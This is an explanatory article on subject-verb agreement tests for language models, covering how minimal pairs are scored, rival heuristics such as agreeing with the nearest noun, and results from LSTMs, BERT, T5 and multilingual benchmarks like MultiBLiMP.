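# Do Grammatical Agreement Tests Show That Language Models Know Grammar?

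## What is an agreement test, and what would count as knowing the rule?

Grammatical agreement is the requirement that the form of one word match a feature of another. In the most familiar English case, a verb must match its subject in number (singular or plural), as in "the key is on the table" and "the keys are on the table". An agreement test checks whether a language model, a computer system that estimates how probable each possible next word is in a text, gives a higher probability to the correct verb form than to the incorrect one. The standard example compares "are" with "is" after "the keys to the cabinet".

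The current line of work began with *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016), which tested LSTMs, a kind of neural network that was then the standard tool for processing text. Researchers still use the method. *Learning from Context* (November 2026), a paper on a new family of text models called jump diffusions, uses test items with the same keys and cabinets.

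*Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of the field, concludes that language models are generally good at choosing the correct verb form, even in nested clauses, but that accuracy falls as the subject and verb move further apart and varies with the particular nouns and verbs. Researchers disagree about whether these results show that models have learned an abstract rule of grammar. The models may instead have picked up cues about word order, word frequency and which words go together, and those cues happen to give the right answer most of the time.

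### The rule

A present-tense English verb takes one form with a singular third-person subject ("the kid plays") and another with a plural one ("the kids play"). When a subject has several words, its head is the noun that the rest of the subject describes or narrows down. In "the keys to the cabinet", the head is "keys", and "to the cabinet" tells the listener which keys. The subject rule is that a verb agrees with the head noun of its subject, wherever that noun stands in the sentence.

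The last clause matters because the head has no fixed position in the string of words. It need not be the noun nearest the verb, as the cabinet example shows. It need not be the first noun either. In "the bankers knew the officer smiles", an example from *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018), "smiles" agrees with "officer". Counting back a set number of words from the verb doesn't work either, because a speaker can always add another modifier, as in "the keys to the cabinet in the hall that my aunt painted last summer are missing".

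The way the words group into phrases determines which noun is the head. Linzen and colleagues built two patterns that differ in one word, "the toys of the boy" and "the toys that the boy". After the first, the next verb agrees with "toys", as in "the toys of the boy are old", while after the second it agrees with "boy", as in "the toys that the boy likes". The nouns and their order are the same, but "that" opens a clause with its own subject. Linzen and Baroni (2020), in *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning*, apply the linguists' slogan "structures, not strings" to agreement. Many linguists regard sensitivity to this kind of structure, which nobody can directly hear or see, as a core property of human grammatical competence. According to *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021), that is why long-distance agreement became a standard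 test for neural networks.

A noun that differs in number from the subject is called an attractor (or "distractor" in some papers) because it may pull the verb towards the wrong form. "Cabinet" is an attractor in "the keys to the cabinet", but "the keys to the cabinets" has no attractor because both nouns are plural. The term comes from psychology, where it is used to describe the same mistake in people.

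### What a language model computes

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It turns each token in the text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it and applies a simple function to the result. The numbers that the layers produce for a given text are called the model's activations.

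The model's weights start out random. During training, the model predicts the next token in a large amount of ordinary text. After its predictions, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Nobody labels the subjects or plural nouns in the text.

Most agreement research concerns two designs. A recurrent network reads from left to right and summarizes what it has read so far in a single vector, the hidden state. To predict the verb after "the keys to the cabinet", it cannot look back at "keys", so the hidden state must still contain the information that the subject is plural after three more words. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with gates, which are learned controls on how much of the state each new word overwrites. Gates help the network retain information for longer.

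The transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, replaces the single summary with attention heads. Each head takes a weighted mixture of the vectors at earlier positions, so information about "keys" can reach the point of prediction directly, however many words intervene. GPT-3 has 96 such heads in each of its 96 layers. Neither design has a built-in grammar or anything labelled "subject". Some transformers, such as BERT, learn to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides. These are called masked language models, and they must be scored slightly differently.

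### Scoring one item

Suppose that after "the keys to the cabinet", a model gives "are" a probability of 0.12 as the next word and "is" a probability of 0.03 (invented figures). The other 0.85 is spread over words such as "were", "in" and "that", which the test does not use. The ratio of the two probabilities is 4, and the base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2, so the log probability of the correct form is 2 bits higher. The same difference appears in surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, which is 3.06 bits for "are" and 5.06 bits for "is".

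The ratio is above 1, so the model passes. In *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) score an item 1 if P(correct form | context) > P(incorrect form | context), and 0 otherwise. The size of the margin doesn't matter, so a model that gave the correct form a probability of 0.031 and the incorrect form 0.030 would also pass. A model's accuracy is the share of items it passes, and guessing would get half of them right.

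The two sentences form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one grammatical respect and only one of them is grammatical. A sentence's probability depends on its length and on how common and plausible its words are, as well as on its grammar, but the sentences in a good pair match in nearly everything except grammar.

Instead of stopping at the verb, one can score the whole sentence. A left-to-right model's probability for a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its successive words. In "the keys to the cabinet are/is on the table", the words before the verb contribute the same factors to both products and cancel. That leaves:

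log ratio of the two sentences = log ratio of "are" to "is" at the verb + log ratio of "on the table" after "are" to "on the table" after "is"

So the whole-sentence score is the verb score plus a term for how well the remaining words fit each form.

Misra (2022) describes *minicons*, free software that computes such scores from models, and its page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, gives scores for this pair from two models. With distilgpt2, a small left-to-right transformer, the surprisal of the whole sentence is 39.88 with "are" and 42.76 with "is". The software uses natural logarithms, so the difference of 2.88 makes the grammatical sentence about 18 times as probable (e^2.88), a margin of 4.2 bits. BERT's totals are 13.96 with "are" and 23.42 with "is", so both models pass. BERT's totals come from hiding each token in turn and adding up the surprisals of the hidden tokens.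 This does not strictly give the probability of the sentence, so the totals can't be used to judge whether BERT is a better model than distilgpt2.

Marvin and Linzen scored whole sentences because they also wanted to test words like "ever". "No students have ever lived here" is grammatical and "most students have ever lived here" is not, but the two differ at the first word and the error only appears at "ever", so there is no single word to compare. For subject-verb agreement in a left-to-right model, scoring the verb alone is the cleaner measure, because other words can affect the score of a whole sentence. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM language model was at chance on whole sentences like "the farmer that the parents love swims", yet at the verb itself it typically gave the grammatical form the higher probability. Words after the verb can also favor one form regardless of the subject. In "the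 girls are friends", the plural "friends" fits "are" better than "is", so *Detecting and Exorcising Statistical Demons from Language Models* (2020) leaves out sentences with "is" or "are" as the main verb.

Verbs that need more than one token are harder to score. Suppose the plural form is one token with a log-probability of −5, while the singular is two tokens with −6 and −0.2, because the ending is easy to guess once the stem is there. Adding the log-probabilities favours the plural (−5 against −6.2), but averaging them favours the singular (−3.1 against −5). *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports that averaging overcorrects in this way in PolyPythia, a family of open models. After the early stages of training, two-token singulars always had a better average than one-token plurals. Newman and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only verbs whose two forms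 are each a single token, which cut their list from 3,562 verbs to 980 for one version of BERT.

A test can also keep the verb and change the subject. Misra's sample code compares "the key to the cabinet is on the table" with "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" in GPT-2, and the average log-probabilities per token are nearly equal, at −4.219 and −4.223. This comparison is also affected by the probabilities of "key" and "keys" themselves, which have nothing to do with agreement. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) instead compares verb forms after a fixed subject, and a model gets credit for an item only if it is right with both the singular and the plural subject. A model that always favoured "is" would therefore get no credit, despite being right on half the sentences. *Learning from Context* sets the same standard, by which changing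 only "key" to "keys" in "the key near the cabinets is still here" should flip the preferred verb.

The score also depends on which verbs are tested. Newman and colleagues imagine a model that, after "the keys to the cabinet", gives more probability to "are" than to "is" but also more to "exists" than to "exist". On "be" alone, the model scores 1 out of 1. Over both verbs it scores 0.5, which measures how systematically it conjugates. If "are" and "exist" together hold 0.7 of the probability on these four forms, a form sampled from the four according to the model's probabilities will be correct 70% of the time.

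### Rival explanations of a correct answer

A model that prefers "are" after "the keys" may have applied the subject rule. At least four cheaper strategies can give the same answer.

The nearest-noun heuristic makes the verb agree with the closest preceding noun. An equally simple heuristic makes it agree with the first noun of the sentence, and Linzen and Baroni cite evidence that LSTMs do give that noun undue weight, even when it is not the head of the subject. A model could also have memorised which nouns go with which verbs. Linzen (2018), in *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?*, gives the example "the dogs playing in the neighborhood park bark". A model that has learned that dogs bark and parks do not could find the subject of this sentence without any grammar.

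Finally, a model might favor whichever verb form is more common. In the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected, 68% of the subjects were singular, so answering "singular" every time scores 68%. The more common form varies by verb. "Is" is more common than "are", but "bark" is more common than "barks" because it is also the infinitive.

The table shows which form each strategy predicts. The correct form comes first in each item. A dash means the strategy predicts neither form, for instance because "is" and "are" both go with almost any noun.

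| Item | Subject rule | Nearest noun | First noun | Word pairs | Commoner form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key is/are | is | is | is | – | is |
| The keys to the cabinet are/is | are | is | are | – | is |
| The key to the cabinets is/are | is | are | is | – | is |
| The bankers know the officer is/are | is | is | are | – | is |
| The banker knows the keys to the cabinet are/is | are | is | is | – | is |
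| The dogs in the park bark/barks | bark | barks | bark | bark | bark |
| The idea in the lamps barks/bark | barks | bark | barks | – | bark |

"The key is" does not distinguish between any of these strategies. A model fails the usual cabinet item if it follows the nearest noun or always favours "is", but passes if it follows the first noun. The last row is a nonce sentence, which is grammatical but meaningless, so a model cannot rely on familiar word pairings.

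The hardest row is the one with the banker and the keys, where the first noun, the nearest noun and the more common verb form all favor "is" and only the head of the subject requires "are". But a model could pass even that row without knowing the rule, by choosing a plural verb whenever any plural noun is around. Marvin and Linzen worry about a similar shortcut, which is to expect plural verbs in sentences with several nouns. Their items therefore come in all four combinations of singular and plural, as in "the farmer(s) near the parent(s)", so that a shortcut that helps in one version leads to errors in another.

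Complete sets like this are hard to find in ordinary text. Marvin and Linzen generated theirs by filling templates with articles, nouns and verbs, which produced about 350,000 pairs covering agreement and two other phenomena. Linzen and colleagues had earlier taken their sentences from Wikipedia, which kept the language natural but left the mix of easy and hard cases to chance.

### Why a high average proves little

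In the Wikipedia count that Linzen reports, 95% of subject-verb dependencies (a dependency is one subject with its verb) had no attractor, and only 0.25% had three or more. Without an attractor, any noun between the subject and verb has the same number as the subject, so the nearest noun gives the right verb form whether or not it is the subject. The nearest-noun heuristic is therefore right on that 95%. It is also right on some of the other 5%, such as "the roses in the vase by the chairs are red", where "vase" is an attractor but the noun nearest the verb, "chairs", is plural like the subject.

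If a model's accuracy is *a* on sentences without attractors and *b* on sentences with them, its overall accuracy is 0.95*a* + 0.05*b*. A model with 97% overall might have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, which is worse than chance on the sentences where the rule and the heuristic can give different answers. It might also have *a* = 0.99 and *b* = 0.59. At 99% overall, *b* could still be as low as 0.8. A model that failed every sentence with three or more attractors would lose a quarter of a percentage point of overall accuracy.

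Linzen and colleagues trained a network on only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, and it still got just 4.2% of the verbs wrong. So a model with hardly any syntax can score in the mid-nineties overall on ordinary English text, and the attractor sentences need a separate score. It also helps to run a weak model on the same items and look at the gap between the two scores. Kristina Gulordava and colleagues, whose work Linzen describes, built a weak model that used only the last four words. In Russian it chose the right verb form 91.5% of the time, 4.6 points below the 96.1% of their full recurrent network.

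### What "abstract knowledge" can mean

A model that passes balanced sets of items, including items with attractors, may or may not have abstract knowledge of the rule, depending on what "abstract knowledge" means. Researchers have used the term in at least three ways.

In the behavioural sense, a model knows the rule if it chooses the right form with new words and in new structures, including combinations that its training text is very unlikely to have contained. Nonce sentences test whether it can do this with new words. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* takes success on them to show that networks extract syntactic rules at a rather abstract level. Marvin and Linzen are more cautious, because their LSTM's accuracy varied from verb to verb even in the simplest sentences, which they would not expect if its syntactic representations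 were fully abstract.

Knowing the rule may also mean that the model has an internal representation of number and subjecthood that is the same for "keys", "dogs" and "senators". Researchers look for this with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property from the model's activations. A model can represent number without representing subjecthood. In the small LSTM that Linzen and colleagues examined, one unit stored the number of the main clause's subject, and another tracked the number of the most recent noun, which would not help the model find the subject.

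The strongest claim is that the model uses such a representation to choose the verb. A successful probe doesn't establish this, because activations can contain information that doesn't affect the output. To test the claim, a researcher can intervene on the activations, changing the stored number from plural to singular, and check whether the model's preferred verb changes from "are" to "is".

Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. A model could get every tested item right by combining many narrow cues, without representing anything that corresponds to "subject". It could store the subject's number without using it. It could also consistently use the number it stores and still fail the test, because that number is the nearest noun's rather than the subject's. Millière divides the research along similar lines, into behavioural, probing and interventional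 studies.

Linguists have long distinguished competence, the grammatical knowledge that a speaker or system has, from performance, what the speaker or system does on a particular occasion. Memory, attention and other factors also affect performance. In Marvin and Linzen's study, people recruited online picked the grammatical sentence in 96% of the simplest pairs and 85% of the pairs with a prepositional phrase between subject and verb. Few would conclude from these errors that the participants lacked the rule.

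An agreement test measures performance, so any claim about competence is an inference. That inference can be wrong because a shortcut can produce right answers without the rule, and a model that has the rule might make mistakes when a sentence is long or its words are rare. Millière thinks it may be premature to assume, as is common in linguistics, that language models capture only patterns of usage and so have no bearing on competence.

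## Do models agree with the subject or with the nearest noun?

In 2016, Linzen and colleagues found that small LSTMs trained on examples labelled singular or plural mostly agreed with the subject. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word agreed with intervening nouns much more often, and it did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. They concluded that word prediction alone was not enough to teach a network agreement. Results from later models trained only on word prediction have overturned that conclusion, but how strongly the nearest noun affects these models depends a good deal on the test.

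### The Wikipedia experiment

Linzen and colleagues searched Wikipedia for sentences of under 50 words with a present-tense verb and cut each one off just before the verb. This gave them about 1.35 million items like "the keys to the cabinet ...". They didn't need to identify the subjects, because the original verb gave the right answer. They trained on 9% of the items, kept 1% for tuning and tested on the other 90%. They needed a large test set because hard sentences are rare.

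In the number-prediction task, an LSTM with 50 units reads the words before the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. It receives each word as an arbitrary symbol, so it can't use the plural ending "-s". It was wrong on 0.83% of items. When no noun came between the subject and the verb, accuracy hardly fell with distance, even at 15 words.

Nouns between the subject and the verb mattered more. When the last of these had the same number as the subject, the error rate was 0.7% for singular subjects and 1.4% for plural ones. When it had the opposite number, making it an attractor, the rates rose to 6.5% and 5.4%. The nearest-noun heuristic gets all of these attractor sentences wrong. A network given only the nouns before the verb, with or without pronouns and names, got 40% to 46% of them wrong, so the full network must have been using information from the other words.

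To test whether more attractors cause more errors, Linzen and colleagues used sentences in which every noun between the subject and the verb had the opposite number from the subject. The network's error rate rose gradually to 17.6% with four attractors, while the noun-only networks reached 84%. With a single attractor, the network's error rate was 3.2% when there was no relative clause, 9.9% when a word such as "that" introduced one, and 25% when the relative clause had no such word, as in "the landmarks this article lists here are". The network seems to have relied heavily on small grammatical words to find where a clause begins. It also predicted a plural verb after "the ship that the player drives", which contains no plural noun, possibly because "drives" can also be a plural noun.

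The same paper then weakened the supervision step by step. A network that also saw the singular form of the upcoming verb had an error rate of 0.8%. One that learned from whole sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical had an error rate of 2.5%. The language model, which learned only to predict the next word, had an error rate of 6.78%, eight times that of the number-prediction network.

A 50-unit network may have little capacity to spare for agreement when it must predict which of 10,000 words comes next, so Linzen and colleagues also tested a Google language model with 1.04 billion parameters (adjustable weights), trained on a billion words. On sentences with one attractor, it was wrong 28.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for their own small language model. With four attractors, it did worse than if it had always answered "singular". These results were the main evidence for the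 claim that networks need direct grammatical supervision.

Google's model did better than this conclusion suggests, though. A model with a 28.5% error rate is right on 71.5% of these sentences, while the nearest-noun heuristic gets all of them wrong. The nearest noun therefore influenced the model's choices but didn't fully determine them.

### Word prediction turns out to be enough for most sentences

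In *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018), Kristina Gulordava and colleagues tested LSTMs trained only to predict the next word. According to Marvin and Linzen, accuracy in English was 81% on corpus sentences and 74% on nonce versions of them. Linzen and Baroni read the study as showing that word prediction alone can teach a network a substantial amount about long-distance agreement, though they add that the LSTMs' competence was far from perfect. Linzen co-wrote both the 2016 paper and this later assessment.

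BERT provided much stronger evidence that models can agree with the subject rather than the nearest noun. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, gave it the 2016 Wikipedia sentences with the verb hidden and compared its scores for the singular and plural forms. BERT Base, the smaller of two BERT models, was right on 97% of sentences with one, two or four attractors and 96% of those with three. The supervised LSTM of 2016 had been right on 95.9% of sentences with one attractor but only 82.4% with four. BERT's accuracy did not visibly fall as the number of attractors grew, even though it had received no grammatical labels.

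Goldberg, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper, had expected BERT to fail. A transformer's only built-in information about word order is a marker for each word's position, and an earlier study by Ke Tran and colleagues had found that an attention-only language model made three times as many agreement errors as an LSTM. BERT's size did not obviously explain its success, since BERT Base beat the larger version in many conditions.

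BERT's results are only loosely comparable with those of the LSTMs. BERT's input includes the words after the verb, which can reveal the correct verb form, so Goldberg dropped items with "is" and "are", along with items whose verb forms were not single tokens in BERT's vocabulary. BERT was also trained on Wikipedia, so its training data may have included some of the test sentences. Sentences newly written for the test avoid this problem.

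### What templates add

Marvin and Linzen's templates produce such sentences. They use separate word lists for people and things, which prevents nonsense like "the apple laughs". The researcher also knows where every noun is and whether it is singular or plural, without relying on an automatic parser, which is more likely to make mistakes on the complicated sentences that the test needs.

Another advantage is that researchers can calculate each heuristic's score before running any model. In the table below, the scores for the nearest-noun and first-noun heuristics follow from the design, which includes every combination of singular and plural nouns. The 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it. Both it and the LSTM were trained on the same 90 million words of Wikipedia. The BERT Base figures come from Goldberg, who ran it on most of the same pairs. All figures are percentages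 correct.

| Construction | Nearest noun | First noun | 5-gram | LSTM | BERT Base | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple: the author **laughs** | 100 | 100 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 96 |
| Clause after a verb: the bankers knew the officer **smiles** | 100 | 50 | 79 | 99 | 83 | 93 |
| Short coordination: the senator smiles and **laughs** | 100 | 100 | 51 | 90 | 89 | 94 |
| Long coordination: the manager writes in a journal every day and **likes** ... | 50 | 100 | 50 | 61 | 98 | 82 |
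| Across a prepositional phrase: the farmer near the parents **smiles** | 50 | 100 | 50 | 57 | 85 | 85 |
| Across a subject relative clause: the officers that love the skater **smile** | 50 | 100 | 50 | 56 | 84 | 88 |
| Across an object relative clause: the farmer that the parents love **swims** | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 89 | 85 |
| The same without "that" | 50 | 100 | 50 | 52 | 86 | 82 |
| Inside an object relative clause: the farmer that the parents **love** swims | 100 | 50 | 50 | 84 | 95 | 78 |
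| The same without "that" | 100 | 50 | 50 | 71 | 79 | 79 |

The LSTM scores higher where the nearest-noun heuristic works better. It gets 71% to 99% where the heuristic is always right and 50% to 61% where the heuristic is right half the time. These scores are for whole sentences, so they understate the LSTM's accuracy at the verb itself. Marvin and Linzen also trained an LSTM to label each word's grammatical role while it learned to predict words. This raised accuracy to 69% across a prepositional phrase and 74% across a subject relative clause, but only to 57% across an object relative clause.

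BERT's scores don't match those of a model that always follows the nearest noun or always follows the first. BERT got 89% on agreement across an object relative clause, where following the nearest noun yields 50%, and 95% on agreement inside one, where following the first noun yields 50%. To do well on both, a model has to treat the sentence's two verbs differently.

BERT scored 83% on sentences like "the bankers knew the officer smiles", while the LSTM scored 99%. Goldberg suspects that the LSTM had overfitted to this construction. Judging from the table, the LSTM may instead have done well because it strongly tends to make the verb agree with the nearest noun, which is the subject in these sentences.

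Marvin and Linzen's LSTM did much worse than Gulordava's results suggested it would. They think their sentences were probably harder than the ones Gulordava and colleagues could find in a fairly small hand-annotated corpus. So in 2018, two LSTMs of the same design, trained on the same kind of text, could score fairly well or poorly depending on the test sentences.

### Requiring both versions to be right

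*A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, by Jennifer Hu and colleagues, reused three of these constructions and scored them more strictly. The attractor is in a prepositional phrase ("the farmer near the clerks knows many people"), a subject relative clause ("the farmer that embarrassed the clerks knows ...") or an object relative clause ("the farmer that the clerks embarrassed knows ..."). Each item has a version with a singular subject and a plural attractor and a version with the numbers swapped, but none in which the two nouns match in number.

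To pass an item, a model must satisfy both of these conditions:

P(knows | the farmer near the clerks) > P(know | the farmer near the clerks)

P(know | the farmers near the clerk) > P(knows | the farmers near the clerk)

A model that always chooses the singular never satisfies the second condition, so it scores 0. The paper's appendix gives 50% as the score of a model that ignores the context. That figure would be right only if each sentence were scored separately.

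The same arithmetic works for other strategies. The next table covers sentences with phrases like "the farmer near the clerks", in which the subject comes first.

| Strategy | All four number combinations, each sentence counted | Mismatched nouns only, each sentence counted | Mismatched nouns only, both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always singular | 50% | 50% | 0% |
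| Nearest noun | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Plural if any noun is plural | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| First noun | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subject rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The strategy in the fourth row scores 75% without using any concept of a subject. That is higher than either of Marvin and Linzen's LSTMs scored on any construction in which a phrase or clause separates the subject from its verb, but lower than BERT's 84% to 89%.

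The first-noun heuristic, which makes the verb agree with the first noun in the sentence, gets a perfect score on all three of Hu and colleagues' agreement suites, so stricter scoring can't detect it. Detecting it requires sentences that put another noun before the subject, such as "the bankers knew the officer smiles" or sentences that test the verb inside an object relative clause.

If a paper reports accuracy separately for singular and plural subjects, readers can calculate limits on the joint score, which is the share of items where the model gets both versions right. With accuracies *s* and *p*, the joint score is at least *s* + *p* − 1 and at most the smaller of the two. A model that is right on 90% of each could have a joint score anywhere from 80% to 90%. A model with accuracies of 100% and 60% has a joint score of exactly 60%, though its average accuracy is 80%.

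Hu and colleagues trained models of several designs on between 1 and 42 million words of news text and also tested ready-made models. They ran 34 test suites, only three of which tested agreement. The models trained on the smallest corpus did poorly on agreement, but the amount of training text made little difference on most other kinds of grammar. The ready-made GPT-2 and the larger GPT-2-XL did better than every other model in each area, including agreement.

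### T5 and the difference between singular and plural

Wilson, Zhou and Frank (2023), in *Subject-verb agreement with Seq2Seq transformers*, used a different task to test which rule a model learns when its training examples fit several. They used T5, a family of transformers that take one text as input and produce another. English past-tense verbs other than "was" and "were" don't show number, so to turn "the professor liked the dean" into the present tense, the model has to choose between "likes" and "like".

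The researchers trained the models on 1,098 such conversions, none with a noun between subject and verb, so the subject was always the nearest preceding noun. The test sentences put one or two other nouns between the subject and the verb, as in "the student near the deans liked the professor". When the models generated the whole sentence, they often garbled it or failed to change the tense. Wilson and colleagues therefore supplied the correct words up to the verb and checked which verb form the model assigned a higher probability.

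They tested 32 models. Nineteen of these, with 16 million to 364 million parameters, shared the same original training text. Among those 19, larger models made fewer errors in most conditions, but even the largest made some. Models often made the verb agree with the subject despite an attractor, but in sentences with three nouns, every model made more errors when the only attractor stood next to the verb than when it stood in the middle. The difference was statistically significant for all but two models.

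More text usually helped too, except for models trained on simple English, either speech to children or the Simple English edition of Wikipedia. With more of this text, these models made more errors when a singular subject was followed by a plural noun right before the verb. The researchers suggest that the models may have overfitted to simple sentences, which rarely contain longer strings of nouns. Such text could plausibly reinforce the nearest-noun heuristic, since simple sentences seldom contradict it, but the study did not test that.

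Most of the T5 models did worse on "the student near the deans" than on "the students near the dean". This is surprising because 89% of the subjects in the conversion examples were singular, which should have favoured singular verbs. Wilson and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may default to the plain form of the verb, "like", when the nouns conflict. Alternatively, the scoring may be flawed. T5 splits some singular verbs into two tokens, such as "like" and "s", so the singular and plural forms differ only after "like". If a model's output had already gone badly wrong before that point, the model might fail to add the "s", and the scoring would count a plural that the model hadn't really predicted.

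Marvin and Linzen's LSTM had the opposite bias and often chose a singular verb even when both nouns were plural. The direction of the bias therefore varies with the model and perhaps with the scoring. Averaging results across singular and plural subjects hides the bias in either direction.

### French participles and explicit heuristics

*Does BERT agree?* (2019) extended the tests beyond English subject-verb agreement to the agreement of nouns with their determiners and adjectives. French has another kind of agreement that is especially useful for distinguishing models that follow the rule from models that use a shortcut. After the auxiliary "avoir" (to have), a past participle agrees with the direct object if the object comes before it. In "les clés que le garçon a perdues" (the keys that the boy has lost), the participle "perdues" is plural because of "clés", even though the subject, "garçon",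 is singular.

Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé (2021) used this construction to compare neural networks with explicit surface heuristics. They found that simple heuristics could reach high accuracy on the task, which casts doubt on whether high scores are evidence of syntax. For example, in "le voisin cherche les clés que le garçon a perdues" (the neighbour is looking for the keys that the boy has lost), agreeing with either the first noun or the nearest noun wrongly gives the singular. But the rule "agree with the noun just before *que*" gives the correct plural without any notion of an object.

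A raw score can't distinguish a model that uses this shortcut from one that has learned the construction. Comparing the model's answers with the shortcut's on each sentence can reveal the difference, because a model that relies on the shortcut should fail where the shortcut fails. The shortcut makes the task easier than it looks, but Li and colleagues concluded from a fine-grained analysis of their results that transformers, unlike LSTMs, do capture a non-trivial amount of grammatical structure.

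*Assessing the Capacity of Transformer to Abstract Syntactic Representations* (Li, Wisniewski and Crabbé, 2023), a follow-up by the same group, compares participle agreement with ordinary subject-verb agreement. Formal grammars treat the two very differently. The participle agrees with an object that has moved to the front of its clause, so a model that had only learned to look for subjects would not be helped by that knowledge when choosing the participle's form.

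### Scores for recent models

By 2020, agreement had become one section of larger benchmarks. The best known is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which covers English. It has 1,000 pairs for each of its sentence types, generated from a vocabulary list and templates. *RuBLiMP* (2024), its Russian counterpart, instead alters sentences from real texts. It also filters out test items that may have appeared in models' training data, a worry Goldberg had about Wikipedia.

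*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) is the widest test of agreement, with 128,321 sentence pairs in 101 languages. It covers agreement in number, person and gender for both verbs and participles. To make each pair, a program takes a sentence from a collection annotated by linguists, finds the subject and its verb, and replaces the verb with a form that doesn't agree.

The program first has to establish that the replacement is an error. In Turkish, a plural subject can take a singular verb, and 84% of plural subjects that precede their verb do so in the annotated texts. A model that preferred the singular there would be following normal usage but would be marked wrong. Jumelet and colleagues therefore discard a type of agreement in a language if the texts show that speakers don't apply it consistently. They also include a larger share of rare kinds of sentences, including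 those with attractors, than a random sample would contain.

They ran 42 large language models on the pairs and compared the probabilities of whole sentences. In the table, "base" means a model after its initial training on text, and "chat" means the same model after further training as an assistant. The Goldfish models are small and trained on one language each, so their average covers only the 70 languages that have a Goldfish model.

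| Model | Parameters | English | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base | 32 billion | 99.5% | 82.7% |
| OLMo 2, chat | 32 billion | 99.1% | 81.5% |
| EuroLLM, base | 9 billion | 99.4% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3, base | 70 billion | 99.0% | 90.2% |
| Llama 3, chat | 70 billion | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Gemma 3, base | 27 billion | 98.6% | 90.2% |
| Gemma 3, chat | 27 billion | 96.0% | 85.8% |
| Aya Expanse, chat | 32 billion | 98.4% | 86.4% |
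| Qwen3, chat | 14 billion | 98.3% | 85.3% |
| Goldfish | 125 million | 96.4% | 93.8% |

Models score almost perfectly in English on this test, and most of their errors are in languages with little text online. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters gets 97.8% on the most common tenth of the languages and 81.1% on the least common 60%. The tiny Goldfish models scored significantly higher than all the large models in 14 languages. Further training as an assistant lowers scores by about three points on average, after controlling for size and model family.

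Jumelet and colleagues don't report accuracy on attractor sentences separately, but we can estimate a rough lower bound. Suppose that attractors appear in 5% of the English items, as they do in ordinary Wikipedia text, and that the nearest-noun heuristic gets all of those wrong. Even if all of OLMo 2's errors fell on attractor sentences, its overall accuracy of 99.5% would mean that it got 90% of them right, so it couldn't be relying on the heuristic alone. The Goldfish model's 96.4% doesn't rule out the heuristic, because in the same worst case it would get only 28% of them right. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a study of how models learn several languages at once, calls MultiBLiMP "fairly simple" because such small models do so well on it.

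Jumelet and colleagues also found that attractors narrow the margin in Llama 3, Gemma 3 and the Goldfish models, while intervening nouns that match the subject widen it. Distance alone doesn't narrow it, just as it had little effect on the LSTM in 2016. The nearest noun therefore still affects the probabilities in recent models, though rarely enough to change the answer in English.

*Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested 11 transformers from four open families and found that attractors in prepositional phrases affect the models much as they affect people, but that models and people differ on object relative clauses.

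### Which models can take the test

All these scores require the probabilities that a model gives to sentences the testers choose. Anyone can get these probabilities from a model with downloadable weights, such as BERT, GPT-2, T5, Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo 2, EuroLLM and Aya Expanse. Testers usually can't get them from models that companies offer only as a service, so they ask those models questions instead.

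Asking a model about grammar is different from testing whether it uses grammar correctly. Arčon, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages*, gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, multiple-choice questions about the structure of 2,660 languages, such as how a language marks plural nouns. It answered 36.7% correctly, the best result of the models they tried but no better than always picking the most common answer. These questions didn't test whether GPT-4o makes the verb agree with the subject in phrases such as "the keys to the cabinet are".

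One can also show a model both sentences of a pair and ask which is grammatical. Results from this method conflict. Jumelet and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-3 did badly when asked, another in which reading the probabilities gave better results, and a third in which asking worked better for larger models. The choice of method can therefore change the ranking of models, and figures obtained by asking shouldn't be compared directly with the ones above. Some pairs suit only one method. *Copy First, Translate Later* left out an Indonesian set because its makers had tested models on it only by asking questions, and because some of its pairs depend on which sentence is more plausible.

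### Scoring the heuristics first

The most useful practice to come out of this work is to list the heuristics that could produce right answers, calculate what each would score in every condition, and then report the model's accuracy on the items where each heuristic fails. Marvin and Linzen's figures for object relative clauses illustrate the benefit. The "Labelled LSTM" in these figures is the one that also learned grammatical roles.

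| Sentence | Nearest noun | Always singular | Plural if any noun is plural | LSTM | Labelled LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author that the minister likes **laughs** | right | right | right | 83% | 77% | 96% |
| The author that the ministers like **laughs** | wrong | right | wrong | 51% | 30% | 90% |
| The authors that the minister likes **laugh** | wrong | wrong | right | 18% | 53% | 77% |
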